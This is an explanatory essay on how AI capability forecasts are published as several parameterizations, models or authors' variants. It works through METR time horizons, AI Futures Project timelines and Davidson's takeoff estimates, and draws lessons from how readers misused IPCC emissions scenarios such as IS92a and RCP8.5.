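# Publishing several versions of an AI forecast side by side, and how readers interpret them

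## What a parameterization is and why forecasters publish several

Forecasts of artificial intelligence estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to reach it by a given year. Forecasters often publish several estimates at once. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts three forecasts on a single chart, one for each author. All three forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027, Halstead by January 2029 and Lifland by January 2030. Other publishers run one model under different assumptions, present rival models side by side, or describe an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same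 future. The practice is older than AI forecasting, and its best-known example is the emissions scenarios of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

When a forecast gives three dates, they may be three people's beliefs, three runs of one model, or three conditional forecasts based on different assumptions. Forecasters' terms for these overlap a good deal, so a small worked example will help define them. The example will forecast the quantity that much recent AI forecasting extrapolates.

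### Time horizon as a measure

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

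The figure is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they finish. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also unusually clean. They are self-contained, automatically scored, and timed on people with no prior knowledge of the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

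Critics challenge that last point most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. If that is right, an AI with a horizon of a working year on METR's tasks would still be far from able to do a year of a real employee's job.

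Two reanalyses bear on whether one can extrapolate the measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the level, unless METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard steps for an AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold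 increases. Outside that range, the relation is close to linear in the logarithm of human time. This is only mildly reassuring for anyone counting doublings from a day upwards, because few tasks that long exist. As late as May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

### The running example

The following example is hypothetical, but its starting point is real. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

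Suppose the horizon is 27 hours in December 2026, and someone wants to know when it will reach 1,728 hours, a little under a working year. Dividing 1,728 by 27 gives 64, or 2^6, so the horizon has to double six times. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is six times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Wait from December 2026 | Horizon reaches 1,728 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18 months | June 2028 |
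| 4 months | 24 months | December 2028 |
| 7 months | 42 months | June 2030 |

None of the three doubling times is outlandish. Three months is slightly faster than the current rate, and the current rate would give a date around September 2028. Four months is the estimate Kokotajlo adopted in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Seven months is roughly the long-run pace. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The model behind the table is crude because it ignores the chance that AI speeds up AI research or that chips or money run short.

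### The terms

A *parameter* is a number that a model needs as input. Here, the starting horizon of 27 hours, the threshold of 1,728 hours and the doubling time are all parameters. A *parameterization* is one complete set of values for a model's parameters, such as 27 hours, 1,728 hours and four months. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven gives a new parameterization of the same model.

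*Variant* is the broader term, covering any version of a forecast published alongside others, however they differ. Each row of the table is a variant. So are the dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly an AI good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers with it. These dates came from quite different methods. Extrapolating from staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The full simulation, restricted to runs that matched a recent METR estimate of how far AI was speeding up progress, gave a median of February 2027.

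A *scenario* describes what would follow if stated conditions held, and it need not be a prediction. "If horizons double every seven months, they reach 1,728 hours in June 2030" is a scenario, and someone who thinks seven months very unlikely can assert it without contradiction. The *central case* is the variant that its publisher offers as the best guess or reference path. If the table's publisher had marked the four-month row "our best guess", December 2028 would be the central case. The table has no central case, and the middle row's position does not make it one.

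The *median* date is the one by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the *mode* is the single most likely date. Suppose a forecaster gives the three rows chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. The mode is June 2028, which has the 40% chance, but the median is December 2028, when the running total first passes 50%. The median is also later than the mode in real AI forecasts, because a milestone can come only a little sooner than expected but may come decades later. In August 2026 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The gap between the 50% and 90% dates is about sixteen times as long as the gap between the 10% and 50% dates.

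A *Monte Carlo run* means running a model many times with parameter values drawn at random from stated distributions. If a computer drew the doubling time evenly from between three and seven months, half of its runs would reach 1,728 hours by June 2029, a date that isn't in the table. The forecaster still has to use judgement to choose the distribution. When several parameters vary at once, the median of all the runs can also differ from the result of one run with every parameter at its median. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) takes its forecasts from the full distribution, but uses the median-parameter run to explain what changed since the project's earlier model, because that run is easier to reason about.

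### A model's output and its author's belief

A forecaster's own belief may differ from a model's output because the model leaves things out. A careful forecaster adjusts the output for these omissions, and the resulting belief is called an *all-things-considered forecast*.

In December 2025, for example, the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder with Lifland's parameter values. Lifland's all-things-considered forecast moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Most of the shift came from concerns that the model contained undiscovered mistakes and that training data might run short in ways the model did not represent. Experience supported the first concern. The group's previous model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone when Lifland's own forecast was 2030, and by the end of 2025 Lifland thought 2030 looked closer to right.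 Kokotajlo, using the same model with different parameter values, kept the median and widened the distribution in both directions.

Forecasters can also adjust towards faster progress. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra suspected that the trend had recently steepened and raised the median forecast to 24 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March one new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours was closer to Cotra's median than to the trend's figure, though the comparison is loose because METR used a different set of tasks.

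A publisher can therefore honestly give two dates for one event, and a reader who sees only one needs to know which it is.

### Reasons for publishing several

The most obvious reason to publish several parameterizations is uncertainty about the parameter values. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. A single date would hide this. In the running example, someone who published only "December 2028" would be relying entirely on a doubling time of four months, when the measured doubling time has ranged from under four months to about seven within the past few years.

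Authors also disagree, and publishing their forecasts separately means they don't have to negotiate a date that none of them believes. In the August 2026 chart, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are more than two years apart, even though the two built the model together and shared the same evidence. Experts more broadly have no consensus that the authors could use instead. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

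Variants can also show which assumption matters, if the publisher changes one thing at a time. In the running example, a starting horizon wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would add or remove 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time. Moving the doubling time from three months to seven adds two years, so the doubling time is more worth refining. Kokotajlo ran the same kind of test on the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Replacing an accelerating growth rate with a plain exponential, while holding every other parameter fixed, delayed the forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. In the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but the doubling time was shortened, METR's data updated and the threshold lowered all at once, so readers can't tell from the published dates how much each change contributed.

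Finally, variants let readers put in their own numbers. Lifland and colleagues published a model small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs: the factor by which AI currently speeds up programmers (Kokotajlo's median was 2), the time in which that factor minus one doubles (five months), and the factor at which the Automated Coder arrives (20). The factor minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to other researchers, but the group's adjusted reading of surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested about 3.5 months. A reader who trusts the surveys can use 3.5 instead and get November 2027. Lifland and colleagues put this small model online as an app, and the full AI Futures Model also accepts visitors' own values.

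All four reasons assume that readers keep the variants distinct and remember what each depends on. Readers may instead fix on one variant, perhaps the first row or the most alarming, and remember "June 2028" as the forecast. They may average the rows, which gives 28 months and a date of April 2029. No row contains that date, and averaging weights the three rows equally, although the publisher never called them equally likely. Or they may ignore the condition and read a conditional path as a prediction. The AI Futures Project's own dates can be misread this way even when they come with full probabilities, because the August 2026 forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume that nobody deliberately slows it by much. Someone who quotes the date without the condition presents what AI developers could do as what they will do.

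## Choosing what differs between the variants

To create variants, forecasters can change the numbers in a model, which shows how much the result depends on each number. They can also change the model itself, which shows whether the result holds under a different account of how AI progress works, or ask different people to choose the numbers, which shows how much informed judgements vary. The charts from all three methods look similar, so a reader can easily mistake a disagreement between two colleagues for the full range of possible outcomes.

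### Changing the parameter values

Tom Davidson's slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* contain an example short enough to check by hand. Its numbers are now out of date because computing and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how long AI takeoff would last, measured from when AI could take over a fifth of the economy's tasks to when it could take over all of them.

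The estimate needs two inputs, the gap in "effective compute" between those two levels of AI and the rate at which developers add effective compute each year. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and Davidson counted it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Dividing the gap by the yearly rate gives the length of takeoff. In the median case, a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude at 1.3 a year takes about 3 years. In the aggressive case, a gap of 1 at 2 a year takes half a year, and in the conservative case, a gap of 8 at 0.5 a year takes 16 years.

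Davidson thought that the arguments for a small gap, such as the large effect of brain size on intelligence, supported 1 or 2 orders of magnitude, and that those for a big gap, such as the huge variety of tasks in the economy, supported 4 to 8. The aggressive case therefore uses 1 and the conservative case uses 8. For the speed, Davidson started from the previous decade's rate of about 1 order of magnitude a year, made up of 0.5 from higher spending, 0.1 from cheaper computing and 0.4 from better algorithms. Davidson then guessed that spending growth would slow to 0.3, while AI's contribution to research would raise the figure for cheaper computing to 0.2 and the figure for better algorithms to 0.8.

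Combining each gap with each speed gives nine lengths of takeoff, in years:

| | 2 a year | 1.3 a year | 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1 | **0.5** | 0.8 | 2 |
| Gap of 3.5 | 1.8 | **2.7** | 7 |
| Gap of 8 | 4 | 6.2 | **16** |

Davidson's three cases are in bold. A publisher could also show the whole grid, and the Bank of England's 2026 scenarios form a grid of nine. The unpublished cells show where the 16 years come from. Compared with the median case, the big gap alone adds 3.5 years and the slow speed alone adds 4.3. Together they add 13.3 years, because the slow speed also applies to every order of magnitude that the big gap adds.

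### How extreme an all-pessimistic case is

Moving every input in the same direction produces a result that is less likely than any of the individual input values. Suppose a result is the sum of three independent inputs, each normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The 90th percentile of each input is 1.28σ above its mean, so setting all three there puts the sum 3.84σ above its own mean. The standard deviation of the sum is √3 × σ, or 1.73σ, because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing 3.84 by 1.73 gives 2.22 standard deviations, which is about the 98.7th percentile. The result therefore has about one chance in 76 of being exceeded, compared with one in ten for each input.

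The effect grows with the number of inputs. Setting two inputs at their 90th percentiles puts their sum near its 96.5th percentile, and setting five there puts it near its 99.8th. Davidson's calculation divides one input by another, which becomes a subtraction after taking logarithms, so the two-input figure would apply if the inputs were independent, lognormal and equally uncertain. But Davidson did not attach percentiles to the 8 and the 0.5, so we can't tell exactly how unlikely 16 years was meant to be. A publisher can get the 90th percentile of a three-input sum by setting each input at about its 77th.

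This assumes the three inputs are independent. If they always rose and fell together, setting each at its 90th percentile would put the sum at its 90th too, and with correlations of 0.5 the sum would be near its 94th. So an all-pessimistic case is reasonable when one cause would push every input the same way. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) sampled the difficulties of several AI milestones with a positive correlation, because they thought that if one proved hard, the others probably would too.

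In Davidson's case the inputs are linked in more than one way. In a post about the full report behind the slides, Davidson argued that the easier it is to build AI that can do every cognitive task, the smaller the gap can be and the faster takeoff goes. But with that difficulty held fixed, a takeoff two years shorter meant that the finished AI arrived three years later in Davidson's model, because AI that could help with research arrived later. Someone who combines an early date with a short takeoff into a "fast" case needs to say which link they mean.

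### One input at a time, or all at random

Changing one input while holding the others at their medians avoids the extreme totals, but the resulting range is too narrow if readers take it as the forecast's full range. In the three-input sum, moving a single input to its 90th percentile moves the total only to its 77th. The method also misses interactions between inputs, like the one in Davidson's grid.

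In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa used a version that misses less, fixing one parameter at a series of values and drawing all the others at random each time. The parameters that delayed the automation of AI research most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much AI has to improve before it can take over more of the work. Even a high value for the first gave a date of only 2034, and Kwa concluded that dates after 2036 would need high values of both. The split between labour and computing in research mattered little, because both were growing fast.

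A full Monte Carlo run varies every input at once. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a 10,000-sample run of Davidson's fuller model. After adjusting the results for what the model left out, Davidson put about 15% on a takeoff of under a year and 60% on one of under five years, assuming no sudden jumps. Davidson also found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years without assuming that the final AI would need at least a hundred times more training compute than the median estimate. By that standard the 16-year case is far out in the tail, which a reader could not tell from the three cases alone.

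Monte Carlo runs also differ in whether they correlate their inputs, which affects how wide the range of results is. Kwa drew every parameter independently, while Lifland and Jurkovic correlated some of theirs. Epoch AI published a second run with a more aggressive distribution for just one input, the computing needed to automate every task. This is a good way to build an optimistic or pessimistic variant because it shifts the disputed assumption and keeps the uncertainty in the others.

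### Changing the model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent, along with two models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The time-horizon model extrapolated METR's measure from 15 minutes, the length of task on which the best public model then succeeded 80% of the time, to a threshold that Lifland put at 10 years of human work and Jurkovic at six weeks. The median doubling time was 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that doublings would slow down. The benchmarks-and-gaps model started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research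 tasks. It then added the time needed to cross seven further gaps, such as learning to work without automatic feedback. With Lifland's values, the first model gave a median of August 2027 and the second December 2028.

The two dates are only 16 months apart. The physicist and blogger titotal (2025) argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that readers should not take this closeness as confirmation, because the second model contained most of the first and so inherited its problems.

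One of those problems was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then even if it starts at a nanosecond. titotal also found that a different three-parameter curve fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well but gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the accelerating curve gave an infinite one.

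Another complaint was about the rule both models used for how much AI speeds up AI research. Applied to past years, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3–30%. And the second model's simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement, not the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. They stood by their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and said the chance was above 10% even with no built-in acceleration. They disagreed more deeply with titotal over method. titotal wanted every component to have a strong conceptual or empirical justification, while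 Lifland thought it better to estimate an important factor by judgement than to leave it out.

Later evidence supports each side on different points. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is shorter than the 4.5 months in the models. But titotal was right to be suspicious of the speed-up rule, in which Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a bug. Halfway between speed-ups of 1.1 and 8.5 times, the intended formula gave 1.87 and the code gave 3.06. The bug moved the median by about nine months. The group's next model, in December 2025, put the arrival of the superhuman coder several years later. The largest single reason was a smaller effect from AI helping with research before that point.

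### When two models count as two pieces of evidence

Two models support a date independently only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. The April 2025 models shared a mistake in how they handled diminishing returns to research. When Lifland corrected it in May 2025, the median moved 13 months later in the time-horizon model and 8 months later in the other. All the corrections together delayed the medians by 18 and 15 months, about as much as the original gap between the models. A reader who had treated that gap as a margin of error would have missed a mistake that moved both dates in the same direction.

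Titotal's complaint about the curve applies less to the benchmarks-and-gaps model than to the other model because, as Lifland and Jurkovic note, built-in acceleration matters much less there. The complaint about AI speeding up research applies fully to both. When titotal compared Lifland's runs with and without that effect, the median was four years later without it.

If the errors of two equally accurate models have a correlation of 0.7, their average is about as informative as 1.2 independent models. Lifland seems to have discounted two models for a similar reason. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's own forecast was later than either model's partly because the framework itself might be poor.

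A structural variant is most informative when it drops the assumption in dispute. In the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, Kwa found that the one for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could by itself move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative model has 8 parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It also rules out accelerating growth and never lets AI do all of the research. It still gave 99% automation of AI research in 2032, so a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the time-horizon extrapolation. But METR describes the parameter values as educated guesses drawn partly from other timelines models, and the growth of computing after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Model's own projection, so an error in that projection would make both models wrong.

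The same caution applies to three estimates that Lifland and colleagues made in August 2026 of the capability needed for an Automated Coder. They based one on time horizons, one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and one on AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's values, all three gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo, who called the answers independent, became somewhat more confident. The methods do use different data, but they all fed into the same model of computing, staff and research, and the same person chose the parameter values for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing values, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement between the methods is therefore decent evidence about the level of capability required, but weak evidence about everything downstream of it.

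### Changing whose judgement supplies the values

A publisher can also keep the model fixed and let several people fill it in. Each set of values is then somebody's best guess, which an aggressive or conservative case need not be. The benchmarks-and-gaps model is a clear example, because Lifland, Jurkovic and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch all used it. Their median estimates for the seven gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were:

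| Gap | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 16 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialist skills | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 32.6 | 42.5 | 74.6 |
| Median arrival | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |

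The sums are only a guide, since adding medians doesn't give the median of the total, but they show where the forecasts disagree. FutureSearch was the most optimistic about longer tasks and the most pessimistic about everything else, especially working without feedback. Lifland expected skill at long tasks with feedback to carry over to tasks without it. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores around ten times as often as human experts, and doubted that agents would soon plan as well as humans without such checks. Researchers could investigate whether the skill carries over, but a single averaged date would have hidden that question.

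The spread between people's medians is a poor measure of how uncertain the date is. Here the medians run from 2027 to 2032, but Lifland's 80% interval within the same model ran from 2025 to beyond 2050. Variants that differ only in whose judgments they use also share the model's structure. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch cautioned that working inside a framework makes it hard to consider every factor, and its forecasters moved their median to 2033 to allow for what the model left out.

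The AI Futures Model of December 2025 features this kind of variant on its website. Its main quantity is effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, along an S-shaped curve. Human and AI coding combine with computing power to produce experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how valuable each one is. The resulting research makes AI software more efficient, with diminishing returns, and this raises effective compute again. In the original version, the Automated Coder arrived when effective compute reached the level corresponding to a chosen time horizon. After that, improvement in research taste was the main factor in how quickly superintelligence followed.

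The site uses the same equations for both versions of the forecast, but with Kokotajlo's parameter values in one and Lifland's in the other. Lifland's values were the default until January 2026, when the AI Futures Project switched to Kokotajlo's because several newspapers had attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo. In comments on the project's blog, Kokotajlo put the model's date for the Automated Coder at about 2029. Lifland's date was late 2030, and Kokotajlo attributed the difference to their "different preferred settings for various parameters".

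One of these settings is the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Lifland's median was 125 years of human work. Kokotajlo set it lower because he thought coding would stop being the bottleneck well before AI reached 125 years. In the running example, 125 work-years of 2,000 hours are about 7.2 doublings beyond 1,728 hours. If every doubling takes four months, those doublings take another 29 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from the current 27 hours, they take 11 months. So two forecasters who both expect acceleration can disagree widely about the threshold and still give fairly similar dates.

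The threshold has mattered less since August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues began to give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland expects that speed-up to grow more slowly than Kokotajlo would otherwise assume. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland, so the two sets of values understate how much their own readings of the evidence differ. An important difference for the period after the Automated Coder is how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo's median for that parameter is 3, Halstead's is 2.69 and Lifland's is 2.3, and a higher value means a faster route to superintelligence.

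Anyone can use the site to trace the rest of the disagreement by loading Lifland's values and replacing them with Kokotajlo's one at a time. Because the parameters interact, it is worth trying a different order before attributing the gap to any one of them.

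## Deciding how many variants to publish and what to call them

The history of climate scenarios suggests that what forecasters call their variants matters more than how many they publish. Climate researchers have made both decisions repeatedly since 1990 and have written down their reasons, so their scenarios offer an unusually long record of how readers responded.

### How IS92a became the default

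Climate modellers use emissions scenarios as inputs. Each scenario sets out how much greenhouse gas people would emit over the coming century under stated assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy. The IPCC's first set, in 1990, included a Scenario A called "Business-as-Usual", and most discussion of continued emissions focused on it. The six scenarios in the second set, in 1992, had plainer labels, IS92a to IS92f. Their annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranged from 4.6 to 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon.

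An IPCC review in 1994 advised analysts to run their climate models on the whole range of the six IS92 scenarios. Numerous studies used only IS92a, and the IPCC later noted that researchers often called it the "business-as-usual" scenario. The review had already explained that this was a mistake, because IS92a was in the middle on global population, economic growth and carbon dioxide but not on some regional assumptions, and because a middle position doesn't make a scenario the most likely one. The reviewers found no objective way to say how likely any of the six was.

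Convenience played a part too. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a national assessment of climate impacts had to choose among finished climate-model runs in mid-1998. Only two models had runs that met most of its criteria, and both had been run only with IS92a, so the assessment team could not have used the full range of scenarios even if it had wanted to. Climate models are expensive to run, and when modellers start with one scenario, everyone who depends on their results is limited to it.

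### Four storylines and no middle

The IPCC published its next set of scenarios in 2000, in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). The writing team settled on four storylines, short accounts of how the world might develop. The IPCC's *Narrative Scenarios and Storylines* explains that an even number helps to avoid the impression that one case is central or most likely. Two would have been too few to show how many forces shape emissions, and more than four would have complicated the work. The team also agreed that there could be no best guess, and it included no "business-as-usual" scenario and no disasters. The IPCC's *Narrative Storylines and Scenario Quantifications* describes the choice of four as an application of Occam's razor, because the team wanted the fewest scenarios that would still make policymakers test their plans against a significant range of futures.

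The team's method also led naturally to four variants. Participants at a 1997 workshop picked two big uncertainties: whether people would put economic growth first (A) or balance it against the environment (B), and whether the world would keep integrating (1) or split into regions (2). Combining the answers gives A1, A2, B1 and B2, with no middle variant.

The scenarios kept their bare titles partly because participants could not agree on better ones. Participants proposed "Golden Economic Age" for A1 and "Clash of Civilizations" for A2. For B2 they proposed "Small Is Beautiful", "Gradually Better", "Muddling Through" and "Dynamics as Usual", which do not seem to describe the same world. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program took this as a sign that the participants disagreed about what the scenario meant. The IPCC's *SRES Scenario Taxonomy* explains the choice differently, saying that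 no short title captured the mix of features in any storyline and that plain titles kept readers from dwelling on the good or bad features. Its summary table still describes technological change in B2 as "dynamics as usual", nearly the same wording as a title the team had rejected.

The team's users wanted a middle case. In June 1998 climate modellers asked for three scenarios: central emissions, high emissions and emissions low enough to stabilize the climate. The team first discussed offering B2 or a version of A1 as the central one, then sent all four and recommended using all four. Some participants still worried that users would treat B2 as the median. The team's early targets for 2100 show why that would have been wrong:

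| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 7.1 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 10.4 |
| World economic output ($ trillion) | 530 | 250 | 340 | 235 |
| Energy use (exajoules) | about 1,700 | 870 | 770 | 950 |

B2 is in between on population and energy, but it has the smallest total output of the four. Its output per person is about $23,000, compared with $17,000 in A2, $48,000 in B1 and $75,000 in A1. Someone studying emissions might reasonably call B2 moderate, but it is one of the two poorer scenarios, which matters when studying how well people could afford to adapt.

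The IPCC recommended that most analyses use more than one of the four families. Most later climate-model work used A2 and B2, sometimes with a version of A1 added. That is well short of all four, but better than IS92a alone. Modellers also split A1 by energy source, making seven groups in total. At the final approval meeting, two fossil-intensive groups were merged after a request from the Saudi delegation, leaving six.

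### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In 2006 the IPCC decided to stop coordinating scenarios itself and leave the work to researchers. The next set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), followed the SRES rules closely. The IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions* (2008) recommends four pathways, because an even number "avoids the natural inclination to select the intermediate case" as the best estimate. It adds that none of them is a forecast, a best guess or the most plausible projection. The pathways were named RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, after the watts of warming that human activity adds per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100 in each.

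Readers given several climate scenarios still treated the highest one, RCP8.5, as the default. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that modellers developed it as a high-emissions scenario, but that both scientific and popular writers widely described it as "business as usual". Some journalists mistook that label for the scenario's purpose. *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, published by Inside Climate News, describes RCP8.5 as meant to give policymakers a glimpse of a "business as usual" world with little or no effort to cut emissions.

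Much of the trouble arises because "business as usual" has two meanings. It can mean a world in which governments never adopt climate policies, which is a useful baseline for measuring what policies achieve. It can also mean that the world carries on as it is now, which is a prediction. In 1990 the two were nearly the same, because governments had few climate policies. By 2020 they differed, because the world already had climate policies and cheap renewable energy. Many readers took RCP8.5 as a prediction, although it fitted only the first meaning.

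Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, puts warming in 2100 at about 2.9°C if current policies continue and at 4.7°C on the highest path of the previous set of scenarios. A plan that holds warming to 2°C therefore avoids 0.9°C of warming compared with current policies and 2.7°C compared with the highest path. Using the highest path as the baseline makes the same plan look three times as effective.

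Some climate scientists objected. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, disputed the argument that business as usual would probably bring only 3°C of warming, rather than the 3–5°C typically cited from past IPCC projections. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the term, as the last IPCC report had already suggested, but thought the change wouldn't make much difference. Schmidt has a point, since a new name doesn't change any simulation, but it does change which simulation an analyst picks as the baseline, and in the example above that choice tripled the apparent benefit.

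RCP8.5 is worth running even if it is very unlikely. The RCPs' designers wanted pathways far enough apart for the effect of emissions to stand out from the climate's natural variability, and a very high path makes that effect easiest to detect. A high path also lets researchers study severe warming, which lower emissions could cause too if the climate is more sensitive than expected. The modelling consortium IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 on the new highest path, which is lower than the old one. None of these reasons justifies calling RCP8.5 "business as usual".

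In its sixth assessment, in 2021, the IPCC judged the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5's to be low, given changes in the energy sector. In May 2026, US President Donald Trump made the much stronger claim that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, pointed out that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios and has called none of them wrong. But people had heard RCP8.5 described as the expected future for years, which made the accusation easier to believe, because retiring a stress test looks like admitting an error to people who took it for a prediction.

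### The newest climate scenarios

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which followed the RCPs, dropped both SRES precautions. There are five SSP storylines, and the second is named "middle-of-the-road". Modellers combine a storyline with a warming number, so SSP5-8.5 is the fossil-fuelled storyline at RCP8.5's level.

Users still choose only a few of the combinations. *Assessing the impact of climate change and rising temperatures on life insurance* (2026) projects deaths under three of them, SSP2-4.5, SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5, and says the lower SSP1-2.6 looks increasingly unlikely under current policy trends. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), a climate-modelling paper from the same month, describes SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5 as implausible too, unless governments reverse their policies on a large scale. By that standard, a reader who takes the insurance study's middle scenario, SSP3-7.0, as the expected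 one is expecting an implausibly high path.

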